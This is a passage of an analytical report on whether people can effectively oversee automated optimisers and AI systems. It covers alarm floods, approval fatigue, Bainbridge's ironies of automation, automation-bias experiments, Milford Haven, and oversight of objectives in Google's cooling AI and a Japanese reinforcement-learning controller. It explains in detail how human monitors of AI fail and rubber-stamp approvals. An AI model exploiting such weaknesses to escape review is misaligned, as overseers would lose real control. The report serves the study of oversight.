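Suppose operators in the invented plant notice 70 per cent of faults and understand 80 per cent of those they notice. In 60 per cent of the cases they understand, they choose the right response and complete it in time. They then stop about a third of all faults (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336), although each step succeeds more often than not. If a perfect alarm made them notice every fault, they would still stop only 48 per cent.

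Adding a second operator helps less when both rely on the same alarm. Two operators working independently would stop 56 per cent of faults. Two who share an alarm notice the same 70 per cent of faults, so together they stop only 51 per cent, and adding more operators could not raise that figure above 70.

An overseer who meets all four conditions for effectiveness, from causal power to fitting intentions, must also be able to act in time. Suppose a cooling pump weakens while the reactor is at 17.8 bar, and the pressure climbs by 0.2 bar a minute. An alarm sounds one minute later, at 18 bar. The protective system shuts the plant down at 20 bar, so the operator has ten minutes from the alarm to find the cause and reduce the throughput. Britain's Health and Safety Executive expects operators to have enough time to respond before conditions escalate, according to its web page *Why is alarm management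 an issue?* Whether ten minutes is enough depends on what the operator already knows when the alarm sounds.

### An hour of approvals

A company might try to avoid such emergencies by having the operator approve each action beforehand. If an optimiser makes twelve proposals an hour and each takes three minutes to check, the operator spends 36 minutes of every hour checking them. A second optimiser working at the same rate would raise that to 72 minutes, so one operator could not check them all.

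Even with a single optimiser, the operator cannot count on all of the remaining 24 minutes for other work. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, cite mental workload research suggesting that people should not be busy for more than 80 per cent of the time available, or 48 minutes an hour. With 36 minutes already taken up, the operator has 12 left for alarms, telephone calls and the rest of the plant.

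Reviews that run longer than the three-minute average also delay the proposals behind them. Suppose one proposal takes 12 minutes because a reading looks odd. If the operator then works through the queue in order, at three minutes each, they catch up at minute 24. They don't approve the proposal that arrived in minute 5 until minute 15, by which time two newer ones are waiting. Meanwhile, the plant either runs on old settings or adopts new ones before anyone has checked them.

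Operators can always catch up by spending less time on each proposal. In 48 minutes, an operator can review the proposals from two optimisers at two minutes per proposal, or from four at one minute. The plant's records would look the same in either case, because every proposal would still be recorded as approved.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Most plants leave routine decisions to the machine and keep a person in reserve for trouble. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this arrangement undermines itself in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about the process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and her central claim was that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

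The problem starts with the designer, who may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, which Bainbridge considers a potentially major source of operating problems, though people who have collected figures on these errors are reluctant to publish them. The designer also leaves operators with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone would do them.

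One such task is taking over by hand. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. The skill fades without practice, so someone who has only watched the screens for years may perform like a novice. That operator can't easily tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the original fault or from their own corrections. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

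Operators also need to know how the plant behaves, and they learn this by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience, because people forget what they do not use. The automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. By 2026 nearly all of those operators will have retired.

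Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In the invented plant, the operator who hears the alarm at 18 bar has ten minutes in total. An operator who has not been following the process will have to act on very little information.

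Watching for rare faults is no easier. Citing Mackworth's vigilance studies of 1950, Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor for faults, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Some companies made operators write down readings regularly to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

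A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If the cooling surfaces in the invented plant become dirty, the control loop opens the water valve a little further and the temperature stays at 180 °C. The operator sees a steady reading until the valve is fully open and the loop can't add any more cooling. Bainbridge recommends that the automatic system monitor the variables it adjusts, such as the valve position, for unusual movements, and that it fail obviously.

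A company installs a computer to make decisions because it can weigh more factors, faster and more precisely, than a person can. For the same reason, a person reviewing its actions can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. Bainbridge concludes that operators can judge the computer's decisions only at "some meta-level", as acceptable or not. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since it is unclear why human judgement should prevail in a disagreement if the company bought the computer because that judgement was inadequate.

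People notice when they have been given such a job. Bainbridge describes it as very boring and very responsible, with no chance to acquire the abilities the responsibility requires. At one automated plant, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

### When the automation misses a fault

*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier studies, and later experiments tested parts of its argument. People make an *omission error* when they overlook a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a *commission error* when they follow its wrong recommendation. *Automation bias* covers both errors, while *complacency* means checking the automation too little.

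*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) measured all of these with 23 engineering students. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other quantities within range. Occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor failed, and an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and recent trends. They also had two small side tasks, because real operators usually have more than one task.

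The researchers warned everyone that the aid might fail. During training, it worked perfectly for one group and missed two out of ten faults for the other. In the 100-minute main session, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. It then handled two more correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and saw misses in training |
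|---|---|---|
| Requests for readings per minute, before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

A warning alone did very little, since four out of five students who had only been warned overlooked the first miss. After experiencing that miss, they did nearly as well as the other group on the second. But neither experience helped with the false diagnosis. Students who followed it had checked about half of the relevant readings for earlier diagnoses, while those who caught it had checked 89 per cent. Yet a fifth of those who followed it had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so they failed at understanding or deciding.

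In an earlier experiment, the same research group gave students the opposite kind of training. Those who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues infer that people develop different levels of trust in different functions of the same device. In the invented plant, an operator who has learned to doubt the pressure sensor might still trust the plant model when the feed is wet.

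These are small groups of students with a few hours' practice, so the exact percentages could easily have been different. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment with the life-support system suggests slightly more hope for reducing omissions, because training that included real failures worked far better than a warning, but its results for commission errors agree with the review.

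A pooled analysis of eighteen experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation suggests that with more automation, routine performance improves but people cope worse when the automation fails. These difficulties seem most likely once the automation goes beyond analysing information and starts selecting actions, as every optimiser does. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, and they regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones. Their objection weakens the case for applying a laboratory figure such as 80 per cent to a refinery, but it gives no reason to think that refinery operators do better.

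### Overseeing AI

Recent studies of people who oversee AI find similar difficulties, though they have mostly asked people about their experience instead of counting the errors they catch. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four groups of specialists had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline cases or on the AI's likely weaknesses, but the workshops can't show whether they caught more mistakes this way.

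The reviewer's task grows with the number of steps an AI agent takes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to such agents. An overseer may have to follow the agent's reasoning, tool choices, messages to other agents and changes of plan, which it produces faster than anyone can read. Many agents also pause to ask for permission. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

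Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time but fail in the cases oversight is meant to catch. They also warn that careless approvals may shape the next version of a language model, since developers commonly use human feedback in training. Their position paper assembles evidence from many fields to support a thesis, and some of that evidence comes from users' own reports.

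A required approval may not count as oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt a distinction between people who form part of a process and people who correct it from outside. Someone who must approve every output is part of the process, and provides no oversight if they approve as a matter of routine. On this view, the operator who approves 96 proposals in a shift is a component of the control system.

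Operators may also hesitate to use the authority their job description grants. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may refrain from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The paper cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

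Sometimes overseers never had the authority to intervene. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group whose members could notice and understand a problem, but EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

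### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, explosions and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarises the investigation by HSE, the regulator. An electrical storm had upset the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to keep part of it running. One control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not leave. The excess eventually reached the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. A pipe there broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, but nobody died.

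There were so many alarms that the operators struggled to notice the important ones, and the false valve reading and screens without an overview of the process made them hard to understand. The operators then kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. Alarm overload was one cause among several, as HSE also found inadequate maintenance and a modification that the company had made without assessing its consequences.

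HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000) reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

Engineers have since agreed on how many alarms a person can handle. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects benchmarks from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682 and the industry guide EEMUA 191. When the plant is running steadily, each operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two is poor. During an upset, it should produce no more than ten in any ten minutes. A higher rate is an *alarm flood*, which ends when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. The plant should spend less than 1 per cent of its time in alarm floods.

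Alarms at Milford Haven came at a rate of 250 in ten minutes, or 125 for each operator, more than twelve times the later limit. EEMUA 191 describes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as definitely excessive and very likely to make operators abandon the alarm system.

An earlier study that Reising and Montgomery report used video recordings of simulator training to estimate that operators take about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. At that speed, two operators could have dealt with 27 of the 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Many alarms in a flood repeat each other or stem from the same cause, so not all of them need a separate response, but an operator has to read an alarm to know whether it does.

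The IChemE Safety Centre uses a much longer time for normal running. It assumes that an operator needs ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. Six alarms an hour therefore take up all of an operator's attention, even though the hands-on work takes only about five minutes. An operator who also has 36 minutes of proposals to review can do both only by interrupting one for the other.

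Optimisers can also add to the alarms. The invented plant runs at 17.8 bar with its alarm at 18, so a disturbance of 0.2 bar sets it off. If this happens three times an hour, that is half the benchmark alarm rate for normal running, and the operator learns that the pressure alarm usually means nothing.

Four years after Milford Haven, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms. The control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or between two and three every ten minutes, and 8,500 during one incident. The daily rate was much lower than Milford Haven's, but still above the level the benchmarks now class as poor.

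Reising and Montgomery's study suggests that alarm floods were common even at companies that took alarms seriously. It covered 37 consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the benchmark for normal running. Only two came close to the benchmark for upsets, and 24 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies acknowledged that their better consoles were over-represented. The figures are more than 20 years old and are weak evidence about plants in 2026, but the benchmarks are still in use.

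### Blame without control

A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if people often cannot do what it demands of them. Ben Green makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green writes that the evidence suggests people are unable to perform the functions these policies assign to them. Green therefore argues that promising human review to catch errors makes flawed algorithms look acceptable and gives officials and suppliers a way to avoid responsibility for them.

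Green instead wants agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the justification. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar gap in guidance for AI agents, which describes what overseers must be able to do but rarely addresses whether they realistically can.

Green writes about government decisions that may affect someone's benefits or liberty, where the right decision is often hard to establish. A chemical plant can more easily supply the evidence, because it can insert faults into a simulator and count how many its operators stop. It has to test a fairly large number of faults, though. If operators stop 7 faults out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent. If they stop 34 out of 100, the range narrows to between 25 and 44 per cent.

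In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of a complex automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* by taking the blame for an accident they had little power to control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public attention settled on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automated flying had given them little practice in the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

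Elish does not argue that operators are never at fault. A crumple zone can arise without anyone intending it, simply because the operator was the last person who could have acted and the log shows that they did not. In the invented plant, the log would record an alarm at 18 bar, an operator on duty and a shutdown ten minutes later, but not that the operator was halfway through checking a proposal or had heard the same alarm twice in the past hour for no reason.

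Investigators can resist this pull. HSE's findings on Milford Haven cover the maintenance, the modification, the screens and the alarms as well as the decision to keep running. They trace the outcome to people who had more control over it than the two operators did. But such an inquiry comes after the accident. A company that wants to know beforehand whether it has built a crumple zone has to compare what it expects of its operators with what they can do.

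### How much better can it get?

None of this proves that oversight of individual actions has to fail. In the life-support experiment, training with real misses raised the share of students who caught the first missed fault from 20 to 82 per cent. Suppose operators in the invented plant improved by the same amount at the first step, while the success rates of the other two steps stayed at 0.8 and 0.6. A few hours of training would then raise their overall success rate fourfold, from about 10 to 39 per cent, but they would still fail to stop most faults.

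Training also has to cover the right failures, and nobody can simulate an unknown one. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general problem-solving strategies and letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise regularly on a simulator where manual control is impractical. The final irony in Bainbridge's paper is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

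Better displays have a more uncertain record. Faas and colleagues studied eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The workload was light, at a minimum of five conversations a week, but the tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their comments had any effect. The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter for choosing which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, and the tutors valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues, but they still doubted whether their work mattered. The researchers attribute this to how the oversight was arranged, since the lecturer had used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors on one course are a narrow basis for general conclusions, but the study does show that a manageable workload is not enough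 to keep people engaged.

Sustained effort can improve alarm systems. The consoles in Reising and Montgomery's study averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, compared with about five in an earlier British survey, though the two samples are not strictly comparable. A third of the consoles in their study met the benchmark for normal running, so it is achievable. Reising and Montgomery found no single measure that explained the good results, and recommend continuous measurement and correction. They think upsets require more advanced techniques, such as alarms that change with the plant's operating mode.

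Companies can also limit what operators have to review. Suppose software in the invented plant passes on only the three proposals an hour from each optimiser that change the settings most. Checking them takes 9 minutes instead of 36, so one operator could oversee five optimisers within the 48-minute limit. But the operator then has no chance of catching a bad proposal that makes only a small change. Somebody also has to check the filter, because it now determines which proposals the operator sees.

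Another option is to slow the machine down. Bainbridge argues that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed people can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way. If the invented plant's optimiser made one proposal an hour, the operator could spend 20 minutes on it and ask an engineer for advice. But the plant would react to disturbances more slowly and would need a wider margin below 18 bar. An extra half bar would cost about 350 euros an hour, or 8,400 euros a day. The company would pay this for every optimiser whose actions it wanted a person to understand.

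## The case for overseeing objectives instead of actions

Slowing an optimiser to a speed that people can follow is expensive. Supporters of objective review would let it run at full speed and have people check its declared objective instead of each action, because the objective rarely changes and governs every action.

In the invented plant, the objective has twelve items to check: three prices, the weight *w*, four limits, the two-hour horizon, the two conditions about pumps and feed, and the instruction for what to do when those conditions fail. An engineer who sets aside two hours on a Monday can spend ten minutes on each. The same two hours would allow 3.6 seconds for each of the week's 2,016 decisions.

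Reviewing objectives also suits people better than reviewing actions. The company bought the optimiser because it calculates temperatures and throughputs better than people do, but someone still has to decide how much wear on the reactor an extra tonne of product is worth. An engineer can make that judgement soundly without being better at the calculations than the optimiser. The engineer also has time to ask the maintenance crew, or to test a new limit on a copy of the software before applying it.

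One correction to an objective applies to every later decision, whereas an operator who reviews actions and wants to keep the pressure below 17 bar has to reject every proposal above that limit, on every shift. Mistakes also carry forward, so an engineer who approves a wrong limit may affect the whole week of production, while an operator who wrongly approves one proposal affects five minutes of it.

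### Four premises

The argument for objective review depends on four premises:

1. Reviewers can foresee from the declared objective how the optimiser will behave (foresight).
2. The declared objective covers what matters (coverage).
3. The optimiser pursues the objective that people declared (pursuit).
4. Reviewers have the authority and the time to change the objective (revision).

The argument requires all four to be true. If they are, people who review the objective have effective control of the optimiser without looking at individual actions.

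Coverage and pursuit together provide tracking, because the objective has to include the relevant reasons (coverage) and determine what the optimiser does (pursuit). The plant fails on coverage because its objective ignores fan noise, and it would still fail if the other three premises held.

A system may fail to pursue its written objective correctly even if that objective is flawless. Suppose a supplier replaces the plant's explicit solver with a learned policy, trained in a simulator that underestimates the pressure by half a bar. Settings that gave 17.8 bar in the simulator give 18.3 bar in the reactor, which exceeds the 18 bar limit the engineer approved.

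Tracing requires foresight, because the responsible person has to understand what the system can do. Suppose the engineer lowers *w* from 20 to 5 without realising that the optimiser will then heat the reactor in one jump instead of two steps. The optimiser still follows an objective that has a term for strain, but the engineer has approved a number without knowing its effect.

Being able to revise the pressure limit quickly matters for both tracking and tracing. If the cheaper gaskets arrive and the engineer knows at once that they leak at 17.5 bar, the limit has to come down. But if only a monthly committee can change it, the optimiser may make up to 8,640 more decisions under the old limit. Tracking then fails because the new fact does not affect the plant's behaviour, and tracing is of little use because the engineer who understands the danger cannot act on it.

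The premises leave out the other part of tracing, which concerns responsibility. An engineer could satisfy all four and still regard leaks as the supplier's problem, so the company has to make clear when it assigns the job that the engineer is responsible for them.

Each premise can also be partly true, and quick revision can make up for limited foresight when mistakes do little harm and are soon visible. The engineer might try a new value of *w* for a day and then check the temperature record. Revision does not help when a mistake destroys the reactor or when nobody notices an omission.

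### People as legislators

A detailed case for giving people this role comes from operations research, a mathematical discipline that helps to run supply chains, hospitals and power grids. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems need more explicit structure as they gain more freedom to act, which they call the "autonomy paradox".

In their account, the task of operations research changes as autonomy increases. When people make the decisions, operations research calculates good plans for them. When software proposes actions, operations research checks the proposals against limits. In fully autonomous operations, such as a factory that runs without staff, its practitioners become architects or legislators who decide which actions the system may take, what it should aim for, which limits it may never cross, what information each part receives and how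 to resolve conflicts. In a robotised warehouse, for example, managers work with rules on zones, priorities and congestion rather than routing individual robots.

Dai and colleagues are particularly concerned with rare disasters, which an objective based on average conditions tends to neglect. They recommend a robust objective of this form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}(P_0)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[C(\theta,x)\right]$$

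Here *θ* is the decision rule, *x* the conditions it meets and *C* the resulting cost. *P*<sub>0</sub> is the designer's best estimate of how likely different conditions are, and 𝒫 is a set of other plausible estimates around it. The formula selects the rule with the lowest expected cost under the worst of these estimates.

In the invented plant, running at 17.8 bar instead of 15 earns an extra 48,000 euros a day. Suppose it also carries a daily risk of a ten-day shutdown, which costs 2.4 million euros. The higher pressure is worth running on average if that risk is below 2 per cent. If the risk estimated from the plant's records is 1 per cent, an optimiser with an ordinary objective chooses 17.8 bar, for an expected gain of 24,000 euros a day. If the engineer cannot rule out 3 per cent, an optimiser with the robust objective chooses 15 bar, because at that risk the higher pressure loses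 an average of 24,000 euros a day. Somebody has to decide how wide a range of risks to treat as plausible, and the optimiser's choice of pressure depends on that decision.

This approach still gives people some role in operation. Dai and colleagues want the system to monitor warning signals, such as how often it reaches a limit. When a signal crosses a hard threshold, the system narrows the range of actions it allows. If the breaches persist, it returns to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise actions before the system takes them. People therefore review actions only in exceptional situations, where they again face the problem of taking over at short notice.

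*Assured Autonomy* is a conceptual paper and does not test whether people can write good rules. It cites simulations of the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise, in which teams of AI agents achieved lower total costs than human teams. The gains depended heavily on explicit objectives, the information the agents shared, and hard limits such as budget caps, which prevented panic ordering. The simulations are evidence that the rules matter a great deal, but they do not show that the people who write the rules can foresee their effects.

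The robust formula also makes it harder to foresee what the system will do. A plant manager can understand "at or below 18 bar" without help, but may need a specialist to explain what a set of probability distributions permits. A manager who signs without that explanation has only nominal control. Dai and colleagues favour determinism because it makes a system easier to audit, but they warn that it can also spread the effects of a wrong specification faster.

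Clemm and colleagues' intents and Baum and colleagues' agendas give people a similar role but involve less mathematics. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, describes a future in which plants learn and adapt with minimal human interaction and operators perform "higher-level optimization tasks".

### Laws, targets and grid rules

People already govern much behaviour without approving each action. Most people would agree that a parliament has some control over traffic when it sets a speed limit, even though it does not decide how fast each driver goes. However, courts can interpret a law in light of its purpose, and a police officer may let an ambulance driver through, whereas an explicit solver applies the formula as written, even in a case its author would have exempted. The solver also searches every five minutes for the most profitable action the limits allow,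 while most drivers do not search for the most advantageous action the highway code allows. Voters can also replace lawmakers, but the plant's neighbours have no vote on its objective.

Management by targets is closer to ordinary working life. A company tells its sales team what to sell this quarter and leaves the methods to them. The target can be short because the staff fill in what it leaves out. They know, for example, not to sell goods that do not exist, and they can object if the target makes no sense. The invented plant's optimiser has only the twelve items in its objective. A language-model agent may fill some of the gaps with what it learned in training, but a reviewer cannot tell which ones from the written goal.

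Power grids are the best comparison, because machines already act under rules that people write. Dai and colleagues describe how grid operators used to carry out adjustments that software recommended. As renewable generation and fast-acting devices spread, control becomes automatic and people focus on the rules, such as how much reserve capacity the grid must hold and how equipment must respond to changes in frequency. Planners also test whether the grid would survive losing one major component and then, after operators have made the permitted corrections, a second.

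These rules apply to many companies and concern quantities that all of them can measure. An objective that one engineer writes for one plant gets much less scrutiny and has to account for things that are harder to measure, such as a neighbour's sleep. Grids also have alarms, automatic protection and, as a last resort, controlled power cuts, so they don't rely on the rules alone.

### Google's cooling systems

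Within two years, Google moved from reviewing actions towards reviewing objectives in its data centres. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to recommend settings for the cooling equipment. The objective was to lower power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations within operating limits. Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves.

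Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, also report a 15 per cent reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used beyond what the computers need. A building with a PUE of 1.20 would improve to 1.17. The evidence they show is a graph of one typical day of testing. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a 2018 critique faulted the 40 per cent claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. It describes a 17.9 per cent cost reduction at Google's data centres, achieved with model predictive control, as rigorously documented.

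Operators at Google's data centres wanted to stop carrying out the AI's cooling recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned useful practices from the system but found that implementing its advice took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI searched for the actions that would use the least energy within its safety constraints, and discarded any whose effects it could not predict with confidence.

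Operators wrote the list of safety constraints, and the local control system checked each of the AI's instructions against a separate set before acting on it. If the AI broke a constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control back to the conventional rules at any time. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrow operating range at first, which limited the savings.

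Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao compare these figures with past performance, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed. They also mention that the AI surprised operators, for example by using winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The surprise was welcome, but it shows that operators could set the AI's limits without foreseeing what it would do within them.

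The later trials in commercial buildings provide better evidence because they compared the AI with a conventional controller under similar conditions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a related system, BCOOLER, at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked with Trane, which provided the building management systems, and alternated BCOOLER with Trane's own controller, usually daily, for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex, and kept to the comfort and equipment limits about as often as Trane's controller.

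BCOOLER's objective was to use as little energy as possible, subject to 83 constraints. Of these, 59 applied to the settings it could choose and 24 to the resulting measurements, such as water temperature. One temperature limit was a nested formula containing six other quantities. The engineer at the invented plant has two hours, which allows ten minutes per item there but would allow less than a minute and a half for each of these constraints.

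Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the first group of constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and measurements for each combination. BCOOLER discarded any that seemed likely to break a limit, with a wider safety margin where the networks' predictions differed, and usually chose the best of the rest. About 5 per cent of the time, or 14 times a day, it tried a promising but less certain option to learn from the result, which someone who read only the objective would not expect.

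This design lies between an explicit solver and a learned policy. The networks learned how the building behaves, but the software applied the written limits each time it made a decision, so a new limit could take effect without retraining.

The facility managers found the constraints hard to write. They could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, which at times left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others were too strict. The researchers discovered this by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of Trane's controller, which sometimes took sensible actions that BCOOLER's constraints ruled out. They then worked with Trane to relax those limits, so in this case people improved the objective by looking at individual actions.

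Early versions of the model largely failed to account for the effect of BCOOLER's own settings, because Trane's controller had rarely varied them in the training data. No review of the objective would have revealed this problem. The researchers found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predictions with what cooling engineers would expect.

In another case, reviewing individual actions could have been misleading. The water supply had an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), measured by the main supply sensor. BCOOLER set a chiller to 47 °F, but the chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the main one, so the supply met the limit at 45 °F. A reviewer looking only at the 47 °F setting might have rejected it as a violation. Whether BCOOLER was right depends on which sensor was faulty. If the main sensor read too low, the water was too warm even though BCOOLER satisfied the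 written limit.

Trane's controller ran the buildings by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Trane's controller took over again if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Either Trane or the researchers could switch BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, but only Trane could switch it back on.

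The current state of these systems is less well documented. Data Centre Magazine (2026), a trade publication, says that Google's data-centre system was still running in January 2026 and that it uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not accept the public evidence that it does, although Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER's core algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. The survey treats the building trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would achieve.

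### A distillation column in Japan

A learned policy has controlled part of a chemical process for more than four years at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, formerly owned by JSR. The plant uses a distillation column to separate butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional controllers could not compensate for changes in the weather and other disturbances.

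JSR set the task and Yokogawa built the controller, which had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level, produce butadiene that met the specification and use as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. These goals can conflict, so the controller's behavior depends heavily on how the training reward weighs them. In a statement published by Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. Matsubara is a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa.

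The companies relied on more than the reward function. They trained the policy in a simulator, then checked how it would have handled past problems and whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which Yokogawa sponsored, reports that engineers returned the policy to training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. At the old rate of one adjustment every 15 minutes, that would be about 17,500 rounds of action review before the policy controlled the valves itself.

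The policy then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or a product that failed the specification. Rules limited its actions, and the plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment. Operators could stop the policy and return to the conventional control system.

Operators were not always sure that they should stop the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators who asked whether it was all right to stop the AI because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. None of the calls led to a takeover, and the operators have since become comfortable with the system. But operators who call for permission to use the stop button have less authority in practice than having the button implies.

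ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of further testing. Yokogawa reports that the controller coped with temperature changes of about 40 °C over the year and maintained the liquid level with 40 per cent less steam than manual control. These figures are weaker evidence than the alternating-day trials of BCOOLER because they come from the supplier and its customer and compare the controller with earlier manual operation.

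Yokogawa's accounts also differ on how much the policy had to change. In 2023 the company wrote that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to its later account, a new, more stable version went into use after the shutdown in spring 2022. The statements may refer to different shutdowns, but a reviewer needs to know whether a change to the plant requires a new policy.

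According to Control Global, the controller was still in routine use in 2026 and had run through regular shutdowns without problems caused by the model. Plant staff say they trust it completely and can always go back to normal operation. However, normal operation meant adjusting these two valves by hand every 15 minutes, a skill operators may lose if the controller keeps working well.

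## Can reviewers foresee what an objective will do?

Google's operators did not foresee that their cooling AI would use winter weather. Other surprises might be less welcome, so the case for reviewing objectives depends on whether people can predict from an objective what the optimiser will do.

Researchers have seldom tested directly whether reviewers can foresee what an objective will do. The closest evidence comes from studies of people checking formal specifications, which are rules for a machine written in logic. Like a declared objective, a specification states what must be true but leaves the method to the machine.

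### Approving rules for a robot

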